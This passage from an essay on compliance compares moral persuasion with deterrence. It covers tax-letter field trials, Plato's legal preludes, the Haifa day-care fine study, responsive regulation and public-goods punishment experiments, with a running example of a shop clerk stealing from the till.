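The warning letter went to 1,724 people. It said that their state and federal returns would be "closely examined", that the department might arrange a face-to-face audit, and that it might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. The department did begin examining the return of everyone who had received the letter.

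About 20,000 people got a letter that listed what taxes were spent on, including schools, health care, police and snow removal, and concluded that "when taxpayers do not pay what they owe, the entire community suffers." Another 20,000 or so got a letter saying that many Minnesotans wrongly believed cheating was routine, and that people who file returns pay 93% of their income tax voluntarily.

Coleman compared each group's change in tax from the previous year with the change among similar people who received no letter. The first row below leaves out people with incomes over $100,000 and adjusts the rest to match the state's population. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

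| Letter | Average extra tax | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | +$41 | −$6 to +$88 |
| What taxes pay for | −$2 | −$53 to +$49 |
| Most people pay | −$8 | −$59 to +$43 |

The warning looks best, but incomes vary so much from year to year that these averages can't rule out that a moral letter worked equally well. Coleman also used a more sensitive measure, the balance people owed or were refunded when they filed. The warning raised this balance by an average of $51, which is unlikely to be chance. The letter about other people's honesty raised it by $12, and the letter about schools and snow removal was followed by slightly larger refunds than no letter at all.

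The warning had its largest effect on people who could easily hide income. Taxpayers with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax (owed on income that no employer withholds tax from) paid $186 more, almost 10% of their usual bill. Everyone else with an income under $100,000 paid $36 more, which was not statistically significant (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001, *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*). We would expect this smaller effect from the Danish audits, since a worker whose employer reports his wages has little to correct. But only about 3% of the state's taxpayers were in the first group, so if everyone had got the warning, most of the extra tax would probably have come from the others.

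The warning may have backfired among the rich. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) found that high earners who got the warning reported much less income than those who didn't. They suggest that such people treat an audit as a negotiation, so expecting one gives them a reason to open with a low figure. The group was small and its incomes fluctuated a lot, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. But for unclear reasons, people who had paid a federal tax penalty the year before also paid less after the warning, by $408 on average.

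Researchers disagree about whether the moral letters had any effect. *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) found little evidence of one overall, though some groups seemed to respond. Coleman thought the letter about other people's honesty had a modest effect. He relied partly on a test that compares people's ranks instead of dollar amounts, but the result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. He also used a computer search to find the groups that had responded most. One such group, 36% of taxpayers, paid $48 more, but Coleman acknowledges that this kind of search tends to exaggerate effects.

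The department therefore sent the same letter again in 1996 to people who hadn't received it before. Coleman (2007) reported that the median increase in tax was $86 among 8,537 people who got the letter and $71 among 8,550 who didn't, and this time the difference was clearly significant. A gain of about $15 is small, but each letter cost about $1. People who got the letter in both years paid no more than those who got it only in the first.

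So one of the moral letters probably worked a little. But it didn't argue that evasion is wrong. It corrected a mistake about what other people do, which might make a taxpayer feel more guilty, or just make him feel conspicuous. The letter that came closest to persuasion, because it gave a reason why evasion harms people, was the one with no detectable effect. (Coleman adds that some people may have read even the friendly letters as a hint that the department was watching them.)

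### Austrian license fees and other trials

A plain letter can also change behavior by reminding people of a bill. In the Minnesota trial, only 600 people were sent a neutral letter, too few to detect such an effect. *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, 2013) varied the text of letters to people suspected of not paying Austria's television license fee, and found that receiving any letter substantially increased compliance.

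Traxler's *Can Moral Suasion Effectively Induce Compliance with the Law?* describes three wordings that were compared with the plain letter. One set out the financial and legal consequences of evasion, another appealed to morals, and a third said that most people comply. Overall, only the threat increased compliance significantly more than the plain letter did. However, the 2009 version of *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* reports that telling people most others comply did help in towns where people believed evasion was common. This agrees with the Minnesota result, since learning that others are honest can only change the mind of someone who thought they weren't.

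*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combined the results of around 70 randomized trials of messages to taxpayers. Without any message, about a quarter of the taxpayers in these trials complied. Simple reminders raised this by 2.7 percentage points. Messages about morals or fairness raised it by 1.4 points more than a reminder did, and warnings raised it by 3.2 points more than a reminder did.

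Out of 1,000 taxpayers, about 250 would comply with no message, 277 with a reminder, 291 with a moral appeal and 309 with a warning. Compared with a reminder, the warning increases compliance by more than twice as much as the moral appeal does. But the warning gets only 18 more people to comply than the moral appeal, and about 690 still don't. The trials give the owner some reason to prefer threats to appeals, but little reason to expect much from either when sent by letter.

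Even these figures may be slightly too high. In a 2019 version of the study, Antinyan and Asatryan found that researchers' selective reporting had somewhat inflated the effects, and that the effects were weaker in the long run and in poorer countries. Messages also seemed to work better on people who were late in paying, some of whom had presumably just forgotten, unlike the clerk, who knows the money isn't his.

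### The people and harms the letters miss

The letter trials measure only what one more appeal or threat adds to what people have already absorbed. Coleman estimated that letters like his could bring in about $100 million a year, or about 3% of the state's income tax, if the department sent them to everyone they worked on. People were already paying the other 97% because employers withheld it, they thought they should pay it, or they were afraid not to. The trials don't show how much of that was due to conscience. Even if the moral letters had done nothing, conscience could still have been preventing far more evasion than audits did.

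A letter is also a very weak form of persuasion. It takes a minute to read, it comes from an organization that wants the reader's money, and he has heard most of its points about right and wrong before. The therapy that halved thefts among men in Liberia took eight weeks of long meetings and daily practice. A threat loses much less force in a letter, because the reader only needs to learn that somebody is going to check. Comparing two letters therefore somewhat understates what moral persuasion can do.

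Most of the people who received these letters presumably had a conscience. An average effect of 1.4 points could come from a few conscientious people who had been careless, even if the letters had no effect on anyone who didn't care. The Minnesota researchers sorted taxpayers by income and by how easily they could cheat, but not by how much they minded cheating. The trials are therefore consistent with the view that threats can influence amoralists and arguments can't, but they aren't direct evidence for it.

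The harms in these trials were also mild, so the trials can't show whether an appeal to conscience would be more or less effective against violence. An unpaid license fee costs each of the other households almost nothing, so it is easy not to feel guilty about it. Most people have a much stronger aversion to hurting someone, which might make the appeal more effective. But it might be less effective because the people who are still violent are disproportionately those who lack that aversion, or who lose their temper before any moral or legal consideration occurs to them.

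A warning works only while people believe it. Minnesota's letter was credible because the department planned to examine all 1,724 returns. Coleman calculated that sending it to every taxpayer with an income under $100,000 might raise $73 million, but the department would have had to promise to examine nearly 1.8 million returns. He doubted that this was practical, and warned that using such letters routinely, or without adequate examinations, might damage compliance in the long run. People who get the letter every January but are never audited will learn to ignore it, and they may then ignore real warnings too.

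The letter about other people's honesty must also be believable, but it doesn't commit the sender to any later action. It is true only if most people are honest, so the Bavarian church could not truthfully have sent it to members who owed the church tax, because almost four-fifths of them were underpaying.

The owner has a similar problem if she puts up a sign saying that she counts the till every Saturday but doesn't count it. The sign takes little effort, and for the first week or two it may work as well as counting. But the clerk can easily test it. If he takes $5 on Friday and nobody has mentioned it by Monday, he has reason to think she isn't counting.

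## Can persuasion and enforcement be used together?

The letter trials compared moral appeals with warnings, but the owner could put both on one sign. She could explain that the shop barely covers its rent, then add that she counts the till every Saturday and will call the police if it is short. In the *Laws*, Plato recommended combining persuasion and threats in this way when writing laws, and thought that no lawgiver had ever done it.

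### Plato's two kinds of doctor

In the *Laws*, an unnamed Athenian and two companions draw up a legal code for Magnesia, an imaginary colony on Crete. The Athenian compares lawgivers to doctors. He says sick slaves usually see doctors who are slaves themselves. Such a doctor explains nothing, prescribes "with the assurance of an autocrat" (in R. G. Bury's translation), and rushes off to the next patient. A doctor who treats free people talks to the patient and his friends, teaches them what he can, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

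The Athenian then writes the same law in two ways. The short version requires a man to marry between the ages of 30 and 35, or pay a fine and lose certain honors. In the long version, the Athenian first tells him that human beings share in immortality by leaving children behind, that nature has given everyone a keen desire for this, and that it is impious to give it up on purpose. Then he states the penalty. He calls the opening part a prelude, like the introduction to a piece of music, and wants one for the whole code and for all but minor laws.

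The comparison with doctors is imperfect, because a free patient could refuse treatment, whereas an unpersuaded bachelor in Magnesia still has to pay. The Athenian doesn't expect much from preludes. He would be content if his words made a listener "a little more docile, because a little less hostile".

Scholars disagree about whether Plato's preludes give citizens reasons or only soothe them. Christopher Bobonich thinks Plato meant them as rational persuasion. *Plato's Laws*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, notes that Plato describes them with words like "teach" and "learn". The prelude to the law against impiety is a long argument from the nature of motion to the existence of gods. In another passage (in the older translation on Ellopos), an untrained doctor laughs at a colleague who talks to his patient almost like a philosopher, and says the patient wants to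 get well, not to become a doctor.

*Preambular Persuasion as Proleptic Engagement*, a paper written for *Classical Quarterly*, surveys Bobonich's critics, who look at what most of the preludes say. R. F. Stalley finds that the preludes are mostly conventional sermons, and calls the argument for marriage "embarrassingly bad" because it never shows that everyone wants immortality or that wanting it means marrying by 35. André Laks thinks Plato described an ideal of lawmaking by discussion, and that the actual preludes fall short of it because of the limits of human nature.

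Baima argues in *Persuasion, Falsehood, and Motivating Reason in Plato's Laws* that many preludes are useful lies. According to one, robbery leads to infertility, and according to another, a man who kills his father will be killed by his own son. Right after the infertility story, the Athenian considers what to tell people who don't care about having children. He is looking for something each listener already wants, much as Williams's theory of reasons would require.

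Bobonich replies that the most frightening stories are for the worst citizens, that a better argument comes before them, and that most persuasion happens through education. *Preambular Persuasion as Proleptic Engagement* proposes, as a compromise, that preludes give provisional reasons that citizens are supposed to outgrow. For example, a man may marry because he wants to be immortal and later value his family for its own sake. This resembles Williams's idea that blame can help create the concern it appeals to.

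A story about divine revenge is a threat that the gods are supposed to carry out, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to think that murder is wrong. Combining a prelude with a penalty makes more sense when the prelude is a real argument. The argument may then stop the clerk who was mistaken about the insurance, and the penalty may stop the one who doesn't care. But Plato assumes that adding a penalty won't undo the effect of the argument.

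### The day-care fines

Evidence against that assumption comes from a study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, that closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centers then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late, and added it to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and the researchers kept counting for four more.

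| Late pick-ups per center per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

So lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended.

The best-known explanation is crowding out, in which a payment or penalty weakens a moral or social motive. At first, parents may have thought the teacher was doing them a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Once there was a fine, they were buying child care, and fairly cheaply, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

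Suppose that arriving late is worth 15 shekels to a father, and that he would feel 20 shekels' worth of guilt about it. He comes on time. The fine adds a certain cost of 10 shekels, because a late parent can't hide. But if he now feels that he has paid for the teacher's time, his guilt may fall to zero. The total cost of being late then drops from 20 shekels to 10, and he comes late. In the earlier notation, if a penalty reduces guilt from *g* to *g*′, it makes someone more reluctant only when

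*pf* > *g* − *g*′.

A clerk who feels no guilt has none to lose, so on this explanation a fine can backfire only on the other staff.

Gneezy and Rustichini's other main explanation could apply to the clerk too. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the center would expel their child. They would have learned from the fine that the owner was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. Using a simple game, Gneezy and Rustichini show that even completely selfish parents would then come late more often, and would continue after the fine ended because they now knew the owner was mild. The data could not show which explanation was right. If it was this one, a vague threat had restrained people better than a small, definite one. Similarly, if the clerk's employer announces that she will dock a thief's pay by $20, the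 clerk may conclude that she won't call the police.

Some researchers have doubted the study itself. In 2005, Econlib quoted the economist Ariel Rubinstein as saying that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) quotes Nick Brown, who thought it odd that the number of children at each center never seemed to change. A reader replied that the paper gives only one enrollment figure per center, which may just be the number registered. Gelman had not examined the study in detail, and neither objection shows that its results are wrong.

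Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated their study in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, a short draft. This time they recorded each family's lateness separately and got the managers' approval for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness rose again in the six centers with a fine and did not fall when the fine ended. It rose most among families that had often been late before. This counts slightly against the guilt explanation, because those families presumably felt the least guilt to begin with, although they may also have had the most to gain from coming late.

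Readers of Gelman's post also discussed an online survey in which people imagined being parents at such a center. Respondents said a fine would make them late less often. Such answers are weak evidence of what people would actually do. But both field studies were small and came from the same two researchers, so their result needs an independent test in real day-care centers.

### When a penalty looks like a price

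Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed fifty experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* and found that crowding out, as in the day-care study, was common. The opposite effect, in which an incentive strengthens a moral motive, seemed less common. They begin with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked for the US president's office in the early 1950s. When a Friday meeting ran late, the staff willingly came back on Saturday because they felt that the work was important and so were they. Then the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, and Saturday meetings almost disappeared.

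The review gives several reasons why an incentive can have this effect. It may reveal something about the person who introduced it, such as distrust of her staff. It may suggest that the situation is a market, where people may do whatever they are willing to pay for. People who dislike being controlled may resent it, and over time it may change what people learn to care about. But Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that well-designed fines can limit crowding out or even reverse it.

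The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished in 1984 between a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. The philosopher Joel Feinberg had already argued in 1965 that punishment expresses condemnation, whereas a parking ticket usually doesn't. People have to work out which kind of penalty they face from its details. A sanction usually gets heavier if someone offends again or on purpose, while a price normally stays the same for everyone.

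The Haifa fine looked like a price in almost every way. It was small, it never increased, it appeared on the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed late. The notice said that some parents had been late and that the fine would start on Sunday. It didn't mention the teachers, so it was the kind of law Plato criticized, one without a prelude.

Ireland introduced a tax of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags in 2002, after a campaign about litter, and bag use fell by about 90%. Bowles has contrasted this with the day-care centres in Haifa, where more parents came late after fines for lateness were introduced, suggesting that the Irish tax worked as a moral message as well as a cost. That may be right, but the tax may also have worked better because bringing a bag to the shop is much easier than leaving work early to collect a child.

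The evidence from the Bavarian church tax is more reassuring. The audit letters had no significant effect on members who had already been paying in full, so a threat aimed at cheats doesn't always weaken the motives of honest people.

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who wants to know only what the courts will do to him. Condemnation does not add to the deterrent effect of a penalty on him unless he minds what people think. The size of the penalty therefore matters most for the clerk who doesn't care about the harm, while other people are more affected than he is by how it is worded. A sign that explains the harm and warns that the police will be called is better for both than one that announces a $20 deduction.

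### Laws that change attitudes

Fyfe thinks that punishment can create an aversion to the acts it punishes, which would be the reverse of crowding out. Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, also think that law can change people's moral views, but they explain why this is hard to prove. They define a law as changing morality if it changes what people do or think by changing how they believe they ought to behave. Their example is a ban on some kinds of insider trading (trading shares on secret information). If people also stopped trading in ways the ban didn't cover, or stopped even when they were certain they wouldn't be caught, the ban had probably changed their moral views.

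The main difficulty is working out whether the law or people's attitudes changed first. American employers may discriminate less because a 1964 law penalizes it, or Congress may have passed the law because attitudes were already changing. Skeptics such as Gerald Rosenberg point out that decades after the Supreme Court banned segregated schools, many American schools and neighborhoods remained segregated in practice. Bilz and Nadler expect law to more easily change the views of people who respect the legal system and don't already have strong convictions about the issue. Many people see their opinions about abortion or the death penalty as facts, so a new law may do little to change those opinions.

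Same-sex marriage in the United States provides some better evidence. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) found that the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling made people think that public support had grown, but did not change their own opinions. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) studied about a million responses to tests of bias against gay people. Bias was already falling, and it fell about twice as fast in states that had passed their own legalization. But it rose in states that legalized same-sex marriage only because of the federal ruling. The states differed in many other ways, so the laws may not have caused all of these changes. Still, the results suggest that people respond worse to a law they think outsiders have imposed on them.

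In 1999 Senegal banned female genital cutting, with prison sentences of six months to five years, while aid groups were already persuading villages to give it up. Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues studied how rural communities reacted in *Legislating Change?* (2013), and found that the ban did little to deter people who supported the practice, some of whom continued it in secret. But where people were already arguing about the practice, the ban encouraged those who had given it up or were thinking of doing so. The threat of prison therefore seems to have helped mainly where persuasion had already started. Secrecy also made the practice harder to detect, which weakened the threat for the people it was most needed to stop.

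People may also obey a law they disagree with because they think the authorities have a right to make it. The psychologist Tom Tyler called this legitimacy. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about minor offenses such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and spoke to about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts were legitimate said they broke the law less often, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. People were more likely to consider the authorities legitimate if the authorities had treated them fairly, whether or not they had got what they wanted.

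This might help with the clerk who thinks the owner exploits her staff. If she listens to his complaint and applies the same rules to everyone, he may choose not to steal from the till even if he still thinks his pay is too low. It would not help with someone who is indifferent to theft, fairness and authority.

Tyler's evidence is a correlation between survey answers, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in 2017 that nobody had shown that fair treatment makes people obey the law. A randomized trial by David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) has since provided better evidence. Some officers in three American cities took a 40-hour course on treating people fairly, and crime fell by 14% where they patrolled, compared with areas patrolled by other officers. But residents did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate, so the reduction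 may have had a different cause from the one Tyler proposed.

### Using force to make people listen

Plato's law against impiety combined argument and punishment in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a citizen of Magnesia who broke this law because of an intellectual mistake would go to prison for at least five years, where he couldn't avoid visits from council members who would try to correct the mistake. If he offended again after his release, he would be executed.

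John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that the human understanding "cannot be compelled to the belief of anything by outward force". A ruler can make a man attend church but can't make him believe its doctrines, and Locke held that attending without belief would not save him. This argument doesn't count against punishing theft, because an owner needs a clerk to leave the money alone, whatever the clerk believes.

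Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, answered Locke in 1690. He agreed that force can't produce belief directly, but thought it could work "indirectly and at a distance". People often ignore good arguments out of laziness or prejudice. A moderate penalty might make them consider the arguments, which could then convince them.

Locke replied that the penalties Proast defended would fall on people who refused to join the national church, including those who had thought hard about it, and would spare those who had joined without thinking. An official can't see whether someone has really considered an argument, so he will be tempted to treat continued disagreement as proof that he hasn't. Every ruler also believes his own religion is the true one, so all of them could use the same excuse.

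These are good reasons not to trust officials with this power, but they don't show that it can never work. Jeremy Waldron argued in 1988 that Proast had found a real gap in Locke's argument. Force can affect what people read and hear, Waldron wrote, and so eventually what they believe. Modern courts rely on something like Proast's idea when they order drunk drivers to attend classes.

A compulsory class might well help the clerk who thought the insurer would pay. But the amoralist could listen carefully, pass the test and still not care. Proast's method is meant for people who have ignored the arguments, whereas the amoralist has already accepted them.

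### Persuading first and escalating later

Persuasion and enforcement can be used one after the other. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argued in *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), a study of coal mine safety, that inspectors should normally try persuasion first and punish when it fails. An inspector who prosecutes every breach spends his time in court, and managers learn to hide dangers from him. If he never prosecutes anyone, companies that care only about profit will ignore him.

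Ian Ayres and Braithwaite developed this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They described a pyramid that starts with persuasion at the bottom and rises through a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty and the suspension of a company's license to its permanent loss at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the bottom, partly because everyone knows that harsher penalties can follow.

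The main advantage of this order is that the regulator doesn't need to know in advance who cares about the rule. Suppose the owner has noticed small amounts missing from the till but doesn't know why the clerk is taking them:

| What she does | Which clerk is likely to stop |
|---|---|
| Explains that the insurance doesn't cover theft by staff | The one who was mistaken |
| Listens to complaints about pay, and offers an advance on wages | The one who felt exploited, or the one in debt |
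| Warns that she will call the police next time | The one who doesn't care, if he believes her |
| Dismisses him and calls the police | Anyone who is left, because he no longer has the keys |

Braithwaite later described the levels similarly, with the first suited to people who want to do right, the next to people who weigh gains and losses, and the last to people who respond to neither reasons nor threats.

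This order should also reduce crowding out. An honest employee who makes a mistake gets an explanation rather than an accusation. The Haifa centers, by contrast, announced their fine even to parents who had never been late. A penalty that follows an ignored explanation is also harder to mistake for a price.

The sorting is not perfect, because an amoralist who expects enforcement to come next may stop stealing after the first conversation and say that she has convinced him. This does no harm as long as she keeps counting the till. If she believes him and stops counting, he can start stealing again.

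Starting gently allows more harm when breaches are hard to detect. Suppose the clerk takes $60 at a time, and the owner notices one theft in ten and never recovers the money. If she dismisses him the first time she notices, he will have stolen ten times on average, for a total of $600. If she dismisses him only at the fourth step, he will have stolen about 40 times, for a total of $2,400. A clerk who knows her policy also knows that he can be caught three times without losing his job. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach therefore works best when a regulator inspects the same mine or nursing home repeatedly.

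Starting with persuasion also fails when the first breach does irreversible harm. Once an explosion has killed miners, it is too late for an inspector to begin with a conversation. He can still use persuasion earlier, over smaller breaches such as a blocked air shaft, if he finds them in time. Murder may not follow any smaller breach, in which case the law has to threaten a severe penalty from the start or make the act physically harder to commit.

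The final penalty must also be believable. A government may be unwilling to close the only hospital in a region or a bank that holds half the country's savings, and the managers will know this. Similarly, the clerk may doubt that the owner would dismiss him if nobody else can run the shop. Moderate penalties help, because a regulator that can only punish by closure will rarely dare to do it.

### A moral message with a specific threat

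Focused deterrence combines an appeal and a threat in the same meeting. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police threatened enforcement against whole gangs, while clergy and youth workers told gang members that the violence had to stop and offered help to those who wanted it. In some later programs, mothers of murdered young men speak, as do former offenders, who are harder to dismiss as outsiders. Because everyone at the meeting hears both the appeal and the threat, the organizers don't need to know which gang members will respond to which.

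A program in Chicago held similar meetings for people on probation or parole with a history of gun or gang crime. Andrew Papachristos, Tracey Meares and Jeffrey Fagan (2007) found that homicide fell more where the program operated than in comparable areas. The meetings were more strongly associated with the fall than the program's other parts, which included longer federal sentences and gun seizures. They were designed to treat people respectfully, in line with Tyler's work, but each one also included a warning about prison, so the study can't show whether anyone's moral views changed.

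Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan (2018) combined 24 evaluations of focused deterrence. The table gives the average reduction in crime, in standard deviations.

| Target of the program | Average reduction |
|---|---|
| Gangs and violent groups | 0.66 |
| High-risk individuals | 0.20 |
| Street drug markets | 0.18 |
| All programs | 0.38 |

The overall effect is moderate, and the effect on gangs is large for a crime program. The larger review of 50 evaluations mentioned earlier also found a clear reduction.

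But none of the 24 studies assigned places or people to the program at random. Cities tend to start such programs when violence is unusually bad, so it might have fallen anyway. The studies that compared more closely matched groups also found smaller effects, so the true average is probably lower than the table shows.

The evaluations compared places that had the whole program with places that had none of it, so they don't show how much the mothers add to the prosecutors' effect. Randomly assigning people to meetings with both groups or only one could show this. Gangs may also have responded best because the threat was collective. Friends who don't want to go to prison for something a member did may restrain him even if he cares nothing for the victims.

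## Who will enforce the rules if nobody cares about them?

A threat to prosecute a whole gang works only if police officers, prosecutors and judges are willing to carry it out. The shop owner also relies on that willingness when she warns her clerk that she will call the police. She needs an officer to act even though he doesn't lose the $800 himself. If everyone were like the clerk, people would hate being robbed but wouldn't care when others were, and it isn't obvious who would make an arrest.

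Kant thought that people who don't care about the rules could still have a working state. In the section *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* of his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that the problem of organizing a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent." He was answering the many people who said that a republic would need a nation of angels, because human beings are too selfish to live under so demanding a constitution.

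Kant's devils need general laws to survive, but each of them secretly wants to exempt himself. The task is to find a constitution under which their selfish aims hold one another in check, so that in public they behave as if they had no such aims. The state can then force a man to be a good citizen even if he is not a good person. Kant thought good morals would follow from a good constitution, not the other way round.

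Kant's devils are more like Hume's sensible knave than Gibbard's Caligula, because they depend on the law and so have something to lose. But Kant says only that the problem must have a solution. He doesn't say which devils would be the judges, or why they would judge honestly.

### Who checks the inspector?

Suppose the owner hires a bookkeeper to check the till, and a report of theft would cost the clerk $1,000. If the bookkeeper cares only about money, the clerk can bribe him to stay quiet, and gains if the bribe is less than $1,000. The owner could pay a bounty for each report, but $500 would be too little, because the clerk could offer $700 and leave both men better off. With a $1,000 bounty, the clerk could no longer gain from a bribe, but the bookkeeper could earn $1,000 by accusing an honest clerk. Somebody would have to judge the accusations, and that person would also need a reason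 to do it properly.

If police, witnesses and judges respond only to sanctions, someone has to sanction them, and someone else has to sanction that person. Relying on disapproval instead doesn't help much because, as Shavell remarks, amoral people rarely reproach others.

*Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order* (Gächter, 2014) describes punishment as a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. If one shopkeeper spends a day in court to get a thief convicted, the neighbors who stayed at home are safer too. A selfish shopkeeper would therefore rather let someone else go to court.

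Enforcement can break down even where it is already working. In *Punish or perish*, Sigmund imagines a population in which most people punish cheats. Some newcomers behave well but never punish anyone. They do as well as everybody else, and slightly better whenever a cheat turns up, because punishing him leaves the punishers worse off. Their numbers can therefore grow until too few punishers are left to deter cheating. The punishers could punish these newcomers too, but then somebody would have to punish people who failed to do that. Sigmund adds that experiments had found no evidence of people punishing others for failing to punish.

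### Rulers and their guards

Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that even a dictator can't rule by fear alone, because the governed always outnumber their rulers and so have force on their side. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his own soldiers by their opinions. A tyrant has only one man's strength, so people who fear him are really afraid of those who will obey him.

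In Hume's view, soldiers may obey a ruler they don't admire. They may think that he has a right to rule, or just that his government benefits people and that no other would be better. Hume even allowed that a tyrant's power could rest on "the presumed opinion of others". Each guard may privately despise the sultan and still obey, because he expects the other guards to kill him if he doesn't. This would explain why a government that looked secure can fall within days, once the guards stop fearing each other.

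In another essay, *Of the Origin of Government*, Hume says that magistrates usually have a visible interest in administering justice impartially, though their passions often lead them astray. That interest gives a judge a selfish reason to be honest, but only in ordinary cases.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart says a legal system can exist even if ordinary citizens obey it only out of fear. But officials must share the rules that settle what counts as law, how to change it and how to decide disputes, accepting them "as common public standards of official behaviour" (quoted in Howarth and Stark, *HLA Hart's secondary rules*). A judge who accepts these rules uses them to guide her own decisions and to criticize colleagues who depart from them. In the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart says one sign of this attitude is that people say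 "It is the law that...", and not just that something unpleasant will happen to those who disobey.

Hart's condition stops the regress, because a judge who accepts the rules doesn't need another judge to make her follow them. Hart did not require officials to think the rules morally good. They might accept them out of habit, long-term self-interest or a wish to do what their colleagues do.

### Three constables who do not care about theft

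The economist Kaushik Basu, in *The republic of beliefs* (2018), argues that expectations alone can sustain enforcement. Economists in Becker's tradition usually assume that the police and courts will carry out whatever the law threatens. Basu instead treats politicians, judges and bureaucrats as people with their own interests. Because a new law is only ink on paper, it can change what people expect each other to do but not what they are able to do.

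For example, a town could have three constables, Ann, Ben and Cal, none of whom cares about theft. They take turns being on duty for a month, always in that order. The constable on duty is supposed to arrest thieves, and to dock $100 from the previous constable's pay if that constable neglected any part of the job. Doing all this is $20 worth of trouble.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are constables whose duties include penalizing a colleague who neglects his or her duty. Ann expects Ben to do his duty next month, so neglecting hers would save her $20 but cost her $100. She therefore does her duty. Ben expects the same of Cal, and Cal expects it of Ann, so they need nobody above them to enforce the rules. A constable who lets a colleague off has also neglected his duty, so he loses $100 himself.

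Now suppose each of them expects the others to do nothing. Doing her duty would cost Ann $20 and save her from no penalty, so she does nothing either, and the same goes for Ben and Cal. Thieves now have nothing to fear, although the people, the pay and the written rules are the same as before. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior.

| Chance that the next constable does the job | Expected loss from neglecting it | Is it worth doing? | Is it still worth doing if a thief offers $60? |
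|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | $50 | Yes | No |
| 10% | $10 | No | No |
| 0 | $0 | No | No |

Basu argues that a law matters because it leads the constables to expect a particular equilibrium. He compares it to a focal point, a choice people make because each expects the others to make it, as when two friends who lose each other in a city both go to the main station. In a 2015 paper that preceded the book, Basu discusses the common complaint that laws in developing countries look good on paper but nobody implements them. His account could explain this, since passing a new law changes nothing if no constable expects the others to take it seriously.

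The example depends on some of the same conditions as the replies to Hobbes's Foole. The constables must not all know of a last month, and each must be able to see what the previous one did. If Ben notices only half of Ann's bribes, taking one costs her $50 on average even when he is certain to do his duty, so she will take the $60 bribe. Hart's kind of acceptance matters most here, because an official who treats the rule as her own standard will refuse a bribe that nobody would ever discover. Police officers and witnesses have many chances to take such bribes, since it is hard to prove that somebody saw a theft and said nothing. So Basu seems right that enforcement doesn't strictly require officials who care, but it would be much less reliable without any.

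### Paying to punish strangers

Experiments suggest that many people will punish wrongdoers even when they gain nothing by it. Most of these experiments use a game in which each of four players gets 20 tokens and may put some into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever contributed it. If all four contribute everything, they end up with 32 tokens each. But a player who keeps his 20 tokens is always 12 tokens better off than if he had contributed them.

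In some versions of the public goods game, players see what the others gave and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tried this in 2000 with groups reshuffled at random every round. Gächter reports that players contributed about 58% of their tokens when they could punish each other and 19% when they couldn't. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter made sure that nobody met the same person twice. Players still paid to punish free riders, and contributions rose from round to round. When the experimenters removed the option to punish, cooperation collapsed almost immediately.

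A punished free rider usually gave more in the next round, but to a group that did not include the punisher. Researchers therefore call this altruistic punishment. Elster (2005) explains that the punishment is altruistic in its consequences, since other people may benefit from the free rider's better behavior. The motive seems to be mostly anger. This helps enforcement, because an angry person doesn't consider leaving the punishment to others.

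The players in these games had lost money to the free riders, whereas police officers and witnesses usually haven't lost anything. Fehr and Fischbacher describe a test closer to that situation in *The nature of human altruism*. One person had 100 units and could share them with someone who had none. A bystander with 50 units could then pay to punish the first person. When the first person gave away less than half, 55% of bystanders punished, although neither of the other two had done anything to them.

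People punish less when it costs them more. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) followed a similar game through successive generations of players. Contributions stayed high when punishing someone cost one cent, but fell to a fairly low level after nine generations when it cost five. Sigmund also notes that players usually earned less on average in the rounds with punishment, though this loss should shrink once most people cooperate and the threat of punishment is enough to keep them cooperating.

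### Cities where players punished the generous

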